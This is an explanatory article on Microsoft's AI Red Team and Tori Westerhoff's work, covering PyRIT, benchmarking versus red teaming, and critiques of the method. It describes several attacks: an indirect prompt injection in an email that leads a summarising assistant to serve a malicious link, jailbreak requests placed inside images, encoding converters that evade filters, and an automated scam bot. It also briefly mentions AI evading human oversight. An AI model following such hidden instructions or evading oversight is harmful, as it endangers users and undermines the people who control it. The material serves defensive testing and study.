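# Tori Westerhoff on Testing Generative AI at Microsoft

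## Who is Tori Westerhoff, and what does Microsoft's AI Red Team do?

Tori (Victoria) Westerhoff leads operations on Microsoft's AI Red Team, the group that attacks the company's high-risk generative AI products before customers can use them. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. AI red teaming means testing an AI model or product for failures by acting as its attackers and its ordinary users.

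Susanna Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a feature Microsoft published in July 2024, traces the term "red team" to Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had a red team play the Soviets and a blue team play the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists borrowed the term a few decades ago for people who try to break a system so that its owners can repair it.

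### Career and public statements

Westerhoff came to red teaming from outside computer security. She studied cognitive neuroscience at Yale, focusing on how people make decisions, and began her career as a consultant on national security strategy. The notice for RAISE's online talk *How Microsoft Blends Safety and Security in AI Red Teaming* lists the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI among the agencies she supported. She also has an MBA. At Microsoft, she led work on People Analytics (the study of data about a company's own workforce) and on ways to make money from augmented and virtual reality before moving to red teaming.

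In The AI Summit Series' interview *From Neuroscience to AI Security* (2025), Westerhoff gave two examples of how a neuroscientist can help a team of hackers. The first was that people have a blind spot in each eye but do not see a hole there, because the brain fills the gap with a smooth continuation of whatever surrounds it. She said models do much the same when they fill in the missing part of a photograph. The second was that people are very good at recognising a face when they can see its eyes, so a tester might cover the eyes in a picture to see whether the model then does something its designers did not want.

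She described the comparison "almost as an allegory or framework", and it supports little more than that. The tendency of both brains and models to fill gaps gives a tester an idea of where to look for weaknesses. But it does not show that a model handles an image the way a brain does, and Westerhoff cited no finding that came from the comparison. Her training may help more directly with conversation. On a Microsoft Research podcast, she said that attacks on chatbots involve a lot of social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines, and that human mental shortcuts gave her a metaphor for finding a model's weaknesses.

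Westerhoff says national security work taught her to trace a fault's effects beyond the product where it appears. She coaches product teams on what could happen a couple of steps after a vulnerability, in the specific industry that uses the software. She credits her tolerance for speed to her years in augmented and virtual reality.

Most of what Westerhoff has said in public dates from the summer of 2025. The AI Summit Series published its interview with her on 8 July, ahead of the AI Summit at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, whose advisory board she had joined. The Microsoft Research podcast came out the same month as the interview. On 27 August she recorded Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* with Roman Lutz, an engineer on the team. Fast Company published shorter remarks from her in March 2026 in *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case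 scenarios*. The RAISE talk is undated, as is her episode of *Ahead of the Breach*, a podcast hosted by Casey Cammilleri that Sprocket Security promotes on its website. Microsoft Research introduced her as a principal director who leads all of the team's security and safety operations and its testing for dangerous capabilities, while Fast Company later called her a principal AI security researcher.

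Her employer hosted one of these friendly conversations, and the host of another was promoting an event she advised, so they are good evidence of how she thinks about the work but weaker evidence of how well it goes. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of the team's experience. Westerhoff is twenty-first of its 26 authors, who write as "we" throughout, and no passage is attributed to her alone.

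### The team and its remit

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the AI Red Team in 2018, according to Ray. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) dates the launch to 2019, but Microsoft's own publications give 2018. The team grew out of the company's existing red teaming, and at first it looked for ordinary security vulnerabilities and for ways to make older machine-learning models misclassify their inputs. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that when OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived, the attacks his team had developed did not work on large language models, and the team had to rebuild its tools and rethink the job.

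Part of the rethinking came from another group at Microsoft. While Siva Kumar's group looked for security holes, Forough Poursabzi led researchers who asked whether generative AI could do harm without a break-in, for instance through faults its makers had overlooked in training. The two groups joined, so the team now looks for both security breaches, such as data theft, and what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, meaning harmful or illegal content and unfair treatment. The team then hired people from other fields. Ray mentions a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, and says the staff spoke 17 languages between them. By June 2026, according to Siva Kumar, the team also had a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist.

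Westerhoff told Talk Python that operations is one of the red team's three pillars. She leads operations, whose staff carry out the attacks. Lutz works in tooling, whose staff watch what the operations staff do and automate the tedious parts. Westerhoff has also mentioned a research function inside the team, which is presumably the third pillar, though she did not say so.

Westerhoff told Fast Company that the team may test a single product feature, a whole system, a copilot (Microsoft's word for an AI assistant) or a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its day). On Talk Python, she said the risks they test for include traditional security, national security, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy (for example, a model that copies or edits itself). She said a tester may go from a national security scenario to a data theft to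 a harrowing subject in a single day.

The team also seeks outside help. In July 2026, Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Microsoft has given unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting outside specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack to take part in tests.

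### Testing before launch

Westerhoff said in the AI Summit interview that a traditional red team exercise is double-blind. The testers imitate an enemy inside a working system, and the people responsible for the product may not know that anyone is there. Microsoft's AI Red Team is instead single-blind. It works with the product team before launch and has inside information about how the product works.

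The terms fit loosely, since it is unclear who is blind when the product team knows about the test and the testers know about the product. On Talk Python, Westerhoff used a better label, "purple teaming", security slang for attackers (red) and defenders (blue) working together. Testers who can ask how a product works spend less time finding out, and engineers can fix faults before they reach users. The drawback is that such an exercise reveals little about whether defenders would notice a real intruder, which a surprise attack does test. Microsoft keeps a separate, traditional red team. Pete Bryan, the AI Red Team's technical lead, told CSO Online that the two teams work together more and more closely because AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions for a user, combine the risks that each team knows best.

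In both July 2025 interviews, Westerhoff described the AI Red Team's place in product development by comparing it to an indicator light on a car's dashboard. She told Microsoft Research that the team does not do the full workup, which is the job of people who measure how common and how serious a fault is. "We also are not the mechanic," she added. The mechanics are the product teams and the platform security staff who build protections for many products at once.

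Her colleagues describe the same division of labour. Ray reports that the red team passes an issue to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which assesses how much of a threat it poses, and that other groups then deal with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the red team's job is only to identify risks, while product teams have the resources to develop remedies. When Microsoft announced the paper in January 2025, it recommended repeated rounds of attack, measurement and repair.

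A successful attack published by the team proves that a failure can happen, but not how often. With generative AI, the rate can vary widely because the same input does not always produce the same output. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that one attack might work once in 100 attempts and another 90 times. Whether a finding makes a product safer depends on people outside Westerhoff's team.

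### The 2025 paper and its model of an attack

Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to a chart by Bullwinkel and colleagues, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, and plugins and copilots made up about 15% each. So roughly three quarters were software containing a model rather than models on their own. The team takes on high-risk products, so these are not a random sample of Microsoft's AI.

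From this experience the authors draw eight lessons:

1. Testers should start from what a system can do and where people will use it.
2. An attacker can often break an AI system with simple methods and has no need to compute gradients, the mathematics by which one can tune an input against a model's inner workings.
3. Red teaming is a different activity from safety benchmarking, which scores models with a fixed set of test prompts on harms that somebody has already defined.
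4. Automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks.
5. Human judgement remains crucial all the same.
6. Responsible AI harms are everywhere, and they are difficult to measure.
7. Language models amplify old security risks and introduce new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish the work of securing AI systems.

The team breaks every attack into the same few components so that it can describe many different failures in one vocabulary. Before describing those components, it helps to define two terms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. In a direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that make a model behave in ways its designer didn't intend. Many jailbreaks work this way, but Westerhoff pointed out on Talk Python that ordinary users can also make a system misbehave by accident.

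In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page, and the model follows them when it reads that content during an ordinary task for the user. Microsoft also calls this cross-prompt injection, or XPIA. Westerhoff sees this area as growing at the pace of AI itself, because each new data source or tool that a company connects to a model gives attackers more to exploit.

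Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate their components with an attack of this indirect kind, on an assistant that summarises email.

| Component | What it covers | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or complete application under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate, hostile or innocent | A scammer |
| Tactics and techniques | The stages of the attack and the methods at each stage | Indirect prompt injection, through an email with hidden instructions |
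| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Language models often fail to separate the designer's instructions from the data they read |
| Impact | The harm that follows | A malicious link, which could lead to stolen data or harmful software on the user's computer |

The scammer in this story sends the user an email containing hidden text and never interacts with the assistant directly. When the user asks for a summary of the email, the model follows the hidden text as an instruction instead of summarising it, and the assistant's answer includes a malicious link. The user then only has to click the link, and has some reason to, since it comes from their own tool rather than a stranger.

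Where possible, the team matches tactics and techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods from MITRE, so that outsiders can compare findings. On the Microsoft Research podcast, Westerhoff argued for shared frameworks like these, saying that without them people worry about the same danger under different names. The actor in the team's scheme can also be an ordinary person who runs into a failure by accident, a case that does not easily fit a conventional model of hacking.

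The scheme's most useful feature is probably that it separates weakness from impact. Two products could confuse instructions with data in the same way, but the confusion could matter far more in one of them. Westerhoff made a similar point when Microsoft Research asked how the team adapts its tests. She said the team always looks for the highest-impact failure, and varies the test according to which systems and data a product can reach and how much people trust it. For example, an assistant that can act on a user's data needs a very different test from one that can't.

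## How does red teaming differ from running a safety benchmark?

A safety benchmark puts the same questions to every model and scores the answers by the same rule, such as the share of illegal requests a model refuses. Anyone can then compare two models' scores, and testing another model takes little extra work. Westerhoff's team changes its tests from one product to the next, so nobody can rank products by its findings. Bullwinkel and colleagues, including Westerhoff, argue that benchmarks cannot replace red teaming.

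Somebody has to define a harm before a benchmark can measure it. A model with new capabilities may also cause new harms that no existing set of prompts covers. The authors give the example of persuasion. A scammer could exploit a model that is much more persuasive than its predecessors, and a benchmark made up of requests for illegal content would not reveal that danger.

The same model also carries different risks in different products. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare using a language model to help with creative writing and using the same model to summarise patients' medical records. A benchmark run on the model gives both products the same score, but an invented detail that is harmless in a short story could lead to the wrong treatment in a medical summary.

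This second argument is weaker, because someone could write a benchmark specifically for summaries of medical records, but nobody can write prompts for a harm that nobody has thought of. The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful and says they can complement red teaming. Once a red team has found and described a new harm, other people can turn the description into test prompts and run them on every later model.

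Westerhoff said on Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation* podcast that other teams at Microsoft handle measurement. Siva Kumar, the red team's founder, wrote in a column for SC Media that red teaming tries to push "beyond measurements" by imitating real attacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, red teaming's key advantage over benchmarks is the freedom to adapt a test to the system.

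### The automated scammer

In one of the paper's case studies, the team explored an undefined harm. They wanted to know whether a state-of-the-art language model could persuade people to do risky things. Testers got the model to accept the task of scamming someone, gave it information about methods of persuasion, and connected it to two widely available tools, one that turned its text into natural-sounding speech and one that turned the listener's speech into text. The resulting system could talk with a victim without a human scammer.

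Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They report no trial on members of the public, so they have no figure for how many people would have fallen for the scam, and no comparison with a human scammer or an older model. The case shows that somebody could put the parts together, but not whether the new model was more persuasive than the old ones, which was the worry that prompted the test. To find out, researchers would need volunteers, a comparison group and a success rate. They would then be measuring a harm the red team had already defined.

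### Planning from the impact backwards

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm that could follow if a product failed, then work back to the ways someone could cause it. A tester who starts with a favourite attack may find a fault that makes no difference to anyone. To anticipate harms, they suggest considering what the system can do and where people will use it.

The team also considers a model's abilities when deciding which attacks to skip. Some jailbreaks disguise a forbidden request in a code, which a small model may be unable to decipher. The authors call such a model "capability constrained" and think that testing it with coded requests would probably waste effort. A small model may also contain too little information about biological weapons to need a test for them. On a benchmark, a small model might score well on coded requests because it couldn't decipher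 them.

More capable models can be easier to attack. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of Microsoft language models, the larger models were generally better at following instructions. This makes them more helpful, but it may also make them more likely to follow the instructions in a jailbreak. It is therefore risky to skip testing an attack because the current model is too weak to follow it, since a product team may later switch to a stronger model that can.

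On the Microsoft Research podcast, Westerhoff called part of the work of tailoring a test to a product "very thesis driven and almost mechanizing empathy". The thesis is a guess about the worst thing that could plausibly happen. The empathy is imagining people's use or misuse of the product in enough detail to act it out before any customer does. The team also adjusts its tests for users' trust, which matters because a trusting user acts on mistakes that a user who checks the assistant's answers will catch. Westerhoff wants product teams to fix the underlying pattern as well as the example her testers bring them.

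She also said she was less interested in any single new test than in a method solid enough for questions "we haven't even thought of". This turns the paper's argument about undefined harms into a goal, but neither she nor her co-authors offer a way to check whether the team has reached it.

The team considers impacts well beyond offensive text. These include the weapons risks that Westerhoff has listed and loss of control, which Fast Company described as situations in which an AI evades human oversight. The article also mentioned help for cybercriminals among the dangers of new AI products. Loss of control does not fit easily into the team's published model of an attack, in which the actor is a person, hostile or innocent. If an AI system evades its overseers on its own, a tester may have no such person to imitate. None of the case studies in the 2025 paper covers a failure of this kind.

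### Simple attacks on whole products

Much academic research on attacking AI relies on gradients, which let a computer adjust an input step by step until the model produces what the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model's inner workings, which most commercial products don't give.

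The paper also cites research on real attackers by Giovanni Apruzzese and others, who studied fraudulent web pages that had slipped past an AI detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo, which require some knowledge of what the detector does but no mathematics.

The team gives the example of a model that takes a picture and a written request together and answers in text. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when testers asked for it in writing, but it often complied when they placed the request inside the picture. The team attributes this to insufficient safety training. A benchmark of only written prompts would have given this model a good safety score.

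Simple attacks work partly because a model is usually only one component of a product, alongside input filters, databases and ordinary code. A filter may stop an attack that works on the model by itself, but the product may also have a security flaw that nobody would find by testing the model alone. In one operation, testers chained several handwritten attacks to find out which internal functions a product had, get the model to write code that used them, and extract private user data.

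The paper bases its case for simple methods on the team's experience, without a side-by-side count of how often simple and gradient-based attacks succeeded on the same products. Its point about access is also weaker for models whose makers release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Microsoft releases the weights of its Phi models, so anyone with enough computing power can calculate gradients for them.

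### Harm to people who attacked nothing

A user may try to defeat a model's protections, or may ask for something innocent and receive harmful content anyway. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the second case is arguably worse when the content is the same, but that most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

They might be right about some kinds of content, such as cruel messages. Someone who forces a chatbot to produce a cruel message expects to see one, while someone who came for advice doesn't, and may be young or unwell. A product that fails in ordinary use can also hurt many more people than the few who try to break it. But the argument doesn't hold for instructions for making a weapon, which are more dangerous in the hands of a person who worked hard to get them.

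Harms of this sort are difficult to score. People can usually reproduce a conventional security hole, explain it and agree on how serious it is. But when a tester finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how often the prompt would do so again, why it worked, or which similar prompts would work too. People may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful, so the authors say evaluators need a detailed policy to judge it by.

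The team ran into these problems when it tested an image generator for gender bias. Testers wrote prompts that described people in various situations without stating their gender, so the generator had to choose. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One prompt described a secretary talking to a boss.

A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary doesn't prove that a generator is biased, because an unbiased one would sometimes draw the same thing. Bias is a pattern across many pictures, so the red team had to count them, much as one would when running a benchmark. A test of fifty pictures is enough to reveal a strong bias but could easily miss a mild one. A generator that drew men and women equally often would still produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 32 in about one test out of 15.

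Bullwinkel and colleagues print four sample pictures and give no totals, so readers can't tell how large the bias was. They also set no standard for a fair result. A company could want the pictures to show equal numbers of men and women or to match the real workforce, and the same 50 pictures might meet only one of those standards.

### Criticism of the method

The 2025 paper acknowledges doubts about whether AI red teaming works and cites three earlier publications on the subject. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct. It examines six exercises that companies and others had made public, including Microsoft's tests of its chatbot Bing Chat. The organisers differed over what red teaming was for, who should do it and what they should publish afterwards.

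Examples of the harmful output had been released in only three of the six cases, those of OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and the first version of Anthropic's Claude. No one had released examples for Bing Chat. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", though they said companies might still use it effectively in private.

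They observed that some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. A red team that works this way finds little that is new, and it may cover fewer kinds of harm than a benchmark, which includes every category on its list. Microsoft's practice of planning backwards from the impact should reduce this risk, although the team has not published evidence that it does.

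Later critics have repeated much of this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that red teaming may sometimes be done for show, and *Security practices in AI development* (2025) says there are still no standards for what a red team's report should disclose. Both draw on the 2024 survey for these points, so they show that the criticism has spread but add little evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. The outcome can depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

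Six researchers at Microsoft, most of them in its research division, make a more precise criticism. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two attack success rates, the percentages that many red teaming studies report, are comparable only if both represent the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. Otherwise, the comparison is like a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

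They found comparisons like this in well-known research. In one study, one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%. But for each request, the researchers used the most successful of 392 answers for the first jailbreak and only one answer for the second, so the gap is weak evidence that the first attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also compared OpenAI's rules with the ten prompts about political activity in another study's set of supposedly harmful requests. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, but seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a high "success rate" on these prompts did not show that a model was unsafe. Benchmarks have the same weakness, because their fixed prompts can also be based on a bad definition of harm.

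The paper exempts red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to show that a failure can happen. Most of the published work by Westerhoff's team is of this kind, including the scam system and the model that followed instructions in pictures. The paper's objection would apply if somebody used such findings to claim that one Microsoft product was safer than another, or safer than it had been a year earlier.

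### In-house testers and outside help

Other critics object to who does the testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which describes a public red teaming exercise, sets out the complaint that in-house teams miss too much. They may know too much about the product in advance, their members may be too alike, and they tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of the ones users would choose. This last point weakens Microsoft's main argument for red teaming. Westerhoff's team may well discover harms that no benchmark covers, but its members decide what to look for, and they can mechanise empathy only for people they can imagine.

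The other two publications that the 2025 paper cites are about audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a framework for companies to audit their own algorithms, so it does not reject in-house testing. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. A company's own employees can do such an audit if they are separate enough from the people who built the system.

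Westerhoff's team might pass that test of independence, though it works closely with product teams. Accountability is harder to establish. The team reports faults to the engineers who can repair them, and Microsoft Research introduced Westerhoff's operations as a source of information for the company's top executives, but people outside can't hold Microsoft to findings they never see. Birhane and colleagues point out a different problem for outside auditors, who often can't get the access they need for a thorough investigation.

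Microsoft now concedes part of the criticism. When Siva Kumar announced the External Red Team Alliance in July 2026, he wrote that many of the most serious failures require expertise or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully reproduce. Microsoft says its grants to universities are unrestricted so that the company doesn't steer the research towards its own product requirements. It did not say whether the outside specialists who join its tests may publish their findings. OpenAI has used external testers for its frontier models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

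In May 2026, Microsoft also announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. They include testing Microsoft's frontier models and their safeguards for risks to national security and large-scale public safety. Microsoft says this testing needs scientific and security expertise that only these institutes and the agencies around them have. The British agreement also covers research on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, which is more relevant to the harms an innocent user might encounter.

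These agreements bring in outside testers, but they only partly answer the critics. Microsoft promised to share what it learns but didn't commit to publishing the results, and it didn't say that either institute could delay a release. The model testing also covers frontier models, whereas most of the products in the 2025 paper were software with a model inside. Government testers who examine only the model could miss faults caused by a product's filters, data and tools.

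Microsoft also plans to develop shared datasets and procedures with CAISI to make adversarial tests more systematic and easier to reproduce. This would address the complaint about inconsistent methods and make part of red teaming more like benchmarking, but testers would still have to look for harms that the shared datasets leave out.

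## How much of the testing can be automated, and what still needs people?

Microsoft's red teamers once did all their testing by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this became impractical as the company built more AI products and the team had to look for more kinds of harm. So the team developed PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source framework that automates parts of red teaming. At first, PyRIT only spared testers from copying prompts out of spreadsheets, by letting them store their old prompts in a database and send them all to a new product with one command.

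### How PyRIT works

Roman Lutz, the engineer who joined Westerhoff on Talk Python, explained how PyRIT works now. A tester chooses a harm to look for and supplies some starting prompts. A language model then writes an attack, PyRIT sends it to the product, and a scorer judges whether the answer is a failure. The scorer can be a model, a fixed rule or a person. If the attack doesn't work, the attacking model gets the result as feedback and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a step limit.

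An ordinary commercial model would refuse to write most of these attacks. Microsoft has retrained a model so that it doesn't refuse, and keeps that model private even though PyRIT is public. A scoring model mustn't refuse either, because it has to assess the harmful answers that successful attacks produce.

Testers can also use converters, small programs that transform a prompt, for instance by translating or encoding it. Some content filters work best on plain English and miss the altered version. Many converters began as tricks that Westerhoff's staff discovered by hand, and people outside Microsoft have contributed others.

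A composite score combines several judgements into one. A tester looking for violent content might count an attack as successful only if the product didn't refuse and a model detected violence in the answer. A refusal can mention violence, so checking only for violence would produce false alarms.

A tester can edit or replace an attack before PyRIT sends it, and can score the product's answer afterward. Lutz said the team built PyRIT with a human red teamer in mind, unlike benchmarking tools that run unattended.

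PyRIT can also operate a web browser, so it can test a product the way a customer would use it. Lutz gave the example of a chat app that somebody forgot to connect to the right version of a model. Testers who went straight to the model would be testing something no customer used. But he admitted user interfaces are hard to automate, partly because of logins.

### How Westerhoff's team divides the work

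Westerhoff told Talk Python that the team uses PyRIT most at the start of a test. Her staff begin with a hypothesis, for example that a new model resembles one they have seen before and will probably be weak against certain techniques and in certain areas of harm. They use PyRIT to test this quickly on a large scale, and the results show where the team needs "extra hands". People then work on those areas and sometimes invent new techniques. When a technique seems robust enough, the team turns it into a PyRIT module that anyone can use in later tests. She said they were starting to do the same with larger methods, such as social engineering.

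This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but the automated run can only find weaknesses that existing techniques expose. A product that resists all those techniques may still be open to an attack that nobody has automated, and testers who look only where the automated run found weaknesses will miss it. Westerhoff didn't say how much time her staff spend on products that do well in the automated run.

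### Rare failures and repeated trials

Automation also lets testers send the same prompt many times, which Bullwinkel and colleagues say helps estimate how likely a failure is. Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, told CSO Online that testers have to evaluate a system repeatedly and under different conditions.

Our own example, with invented numbers, shows how many tries this can take. Suppose that a product fails once in 100 tries on average, and that the tries are independent. The chance of no failures in 50 tries is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. So 50 tries per prompt, the number the team used in its test of an image generator, would miss this failure more often than not. A tester would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

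For a failure that happens once in 10,000 tries, the number rises to about 30,000. Nobody could do that by hand for many prompts. But a product that handles a million conversations a day would fail this way about 100 times a day.

### Why scoring is hard

Somebody or something then has to judge all the answers. Lutz called scoring arguably one of the hardest problems in automated red teaming. He said "the last thing you want" is a scorer that is 80% accurate, because people would still have to check everything by hand.

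Another invented example shows why. Suppose 100 of a product's 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the scorer correctly classifies 80% of the harmful outputs and 80% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 harmful outputs, but also a fifth of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 1,980. Only about 4% of its 2,060 flags are correct, and the 20 harmful outputs it missed are mixed in with thousands of harmless ones.

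Lutz's objection is a little too strong. Someone who read only the flagged outputs would read about a fifth of the total and find 80 of the 100 harmful ones. That is good enough for a team that needs one example to prove that a failure can happen, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to find every failure or measure how common failures are. Someone who counted the flags would conclude that the product fails 21% of the time, when the true figure is 1%.

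How much of the testing can be automated depends largely on how safe the product already is, because safer models need more accurate scorers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the AI company Scale, reports the results of 1,849 prompts about misuse in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. If the imaginary 80% scorer judged a model that failed 44% of the time, about three quarters of its flags would be correct. On a model that failed 1% of the time, only about 4% would be.

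Composite scores help reduce false flags, but they can miss more harmful outputs. If two 80% scorers made their mistakes independently, and the team counted only the outputs that both flagged, about 14% of the flags would be correct instead of 4%. But the pair would miss 36 of the 100 harmful outputs instead of 20. Real scorers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which would make the improvement smaller.

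False alarms are common in practice too. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) adapted the search algorithm Go-Explore to red teaming. In one three-minute run, only five of the program's 26 reported findings were real attacks. Another version reported seven findings, three of them real. These numbers are too small to show which version was better.

### Microsoft's automated product for customers

In April 2025, Microsoft began offering some of this automation to its customers. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview of a tool that builds PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, the company's platform for developing AI applications. According to Microsoft's documentation for the AI Red Teaming Agent, the tool attacks a model or application automatically, scores each pair of attack and answer, and produces a scorecard that includes an attack success rate. In November, Microsoft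 (2025) extended the preview to systems of AI agents.

Westerhoff told Microsoft Research that the tool offers "a little taste of what we do day to day", which seems fair. Customers get something like the broad automated run, but they have to supply their own people to investigate the weak spots. The tool is also much closer than PyRIT to something a person can start and leave running. The attack success rate can be badly wrong if the scorer is, as the example above shows.

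The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT also has no built-in model of an agent's state, permissions or tool use. A PyRIT test that refers to an agent's permissions is simulating them, so a good result doesn't prove that the real controls work.

### What people add

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that tools like PyRIT should not completely replace people in red teaming, because the work requires expertise, cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence.

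In January 2025, a model could judge whether an answer contained hate speech or explicit sexual content, but it was less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team had called in experts on several operations because neither its staff nor a model could assess how dangerous an answer was. Models are far more knowledgeable now, but in November 2026 Oathout and colleagues at Scale still recommended that cybersecurity experts judge whether software an AI agent has built is dangerous. Scale sells services to AI developers, so it isn't a neutral source.

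The paper's main evidence on culture points partly the other way. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft had done the models' post-training, which includes safety training, only in English. Yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages.

This may not be true of every language. All four have plenty of written text for a model to learn from, and the authors say that languages with less text need further study. If it were true of every language, a company would have less need for testers who speak them. But a model that has learned to refuse in English has also learned an English speaker's idea of what to refuse. Someone who knows another country's politics may recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to an outsider, and translating the test prompts would not help an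 outsider recognise it.

The argument from emotional intelligence concerns conversations with users who aren't trying to attack the system. In one case study, testers played chatbot users in distress, including people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice, or said they intended to harm themselves. They held conversations of several turns because the same reply may be kind in one context and harmful in another.

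The team was writing guidelines for these tests with Microsoft Research and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and sort the possible harms to the user by severity. The paper does not report how any chatbot performed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that only people can assess the full range of interactions that users might have with an AI system. They don't test this claim by comparing people's judgements with a model's. A model could use the examples in their guidelines to score conversations, which might weaken the claim. People would still have to write the guidelines and check that the model applies them properly, but they might not have to read every conversation.

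### The strain on testers

Automation can make the work less draining for testers. Westerhoff told Talk Python that some of what her team tests is "quite visceral", and that moving between so many subjects is tiring in itself. PyRIT lets the team test for very harmful material without making staff read thousands or even hundreds of thousands of outputs.

The host asked whether Westerhoff's team could find a pattern and then avoid looking at the outputs. She said she loved the vision, but that scoring was hard and her team was still very involved. She gave no figures for how much less output the team now reads.

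Automation may also leave people with a harder mix of cases. Models are best at scoring blatant cases, so people get the ambiguous ones and the weak points where a product is already producing harmful material. Bullwinkel and colleagues say red teams need mental health support and procedures that let testers step away.

In April 2026, a workshop at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, addressed the same conflict between scale and wellbeing. One of its organisers was Bolor-Erdene Jagdagdorj, a co-author of Microsoft's 2025 paper. The organisers' summary, *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), proposes work on calibration, or ways to bring automated testing into line with experts' judgement, but reports no results.

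### Does the case for people still hold?

The largest comparison of human and automated attacks favours automation. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. In the 400 days ending in March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

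This was not a controlled experiment, because users chose their own methods. Those who knew how to automate an attack may already have been more skilled or more persistent. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation, partly from the number of attempts. They first labeled sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so people who gave up early probably lowered the manual score.

The automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and the manual ones eight. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that this difference is hard to correct for, because an automated method may need many more attempts than a person and still find more failures in less time. The paper also warns against comparing a machine with the average human in an open competition, because many entrants are beginners.

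Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise strategies and machines carry them out, much as Westerhoff's team does. Their data only weakly support this. Users who relied entirely on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1%, possibly because they turned to automation only after failing to solve a hard challenge by hand. Successful manual users were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for automated ones, but few people would bother to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes.

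The study also doesn't test the part of the job that Lutz finds hardest, judging whether a reply is harmful. A Crucible challenge has a definite solution, and the website can check automatically whether a user has found it, so nobody has to decide whether a reply would hurt a grieving person or help someone make a weapon. The results are good evidence that automation helps attackers get past a model's defences, but they are no evidence that a machine can judge the model's replies.

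Other research suggests that people and automated methods find different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods discover, but automated methods don't tend to find some strategies that people invented, such as spreading an attack over several messages. These strategies often work on many models. CSO Online credits curious users with many of the most significant jailbreaks.

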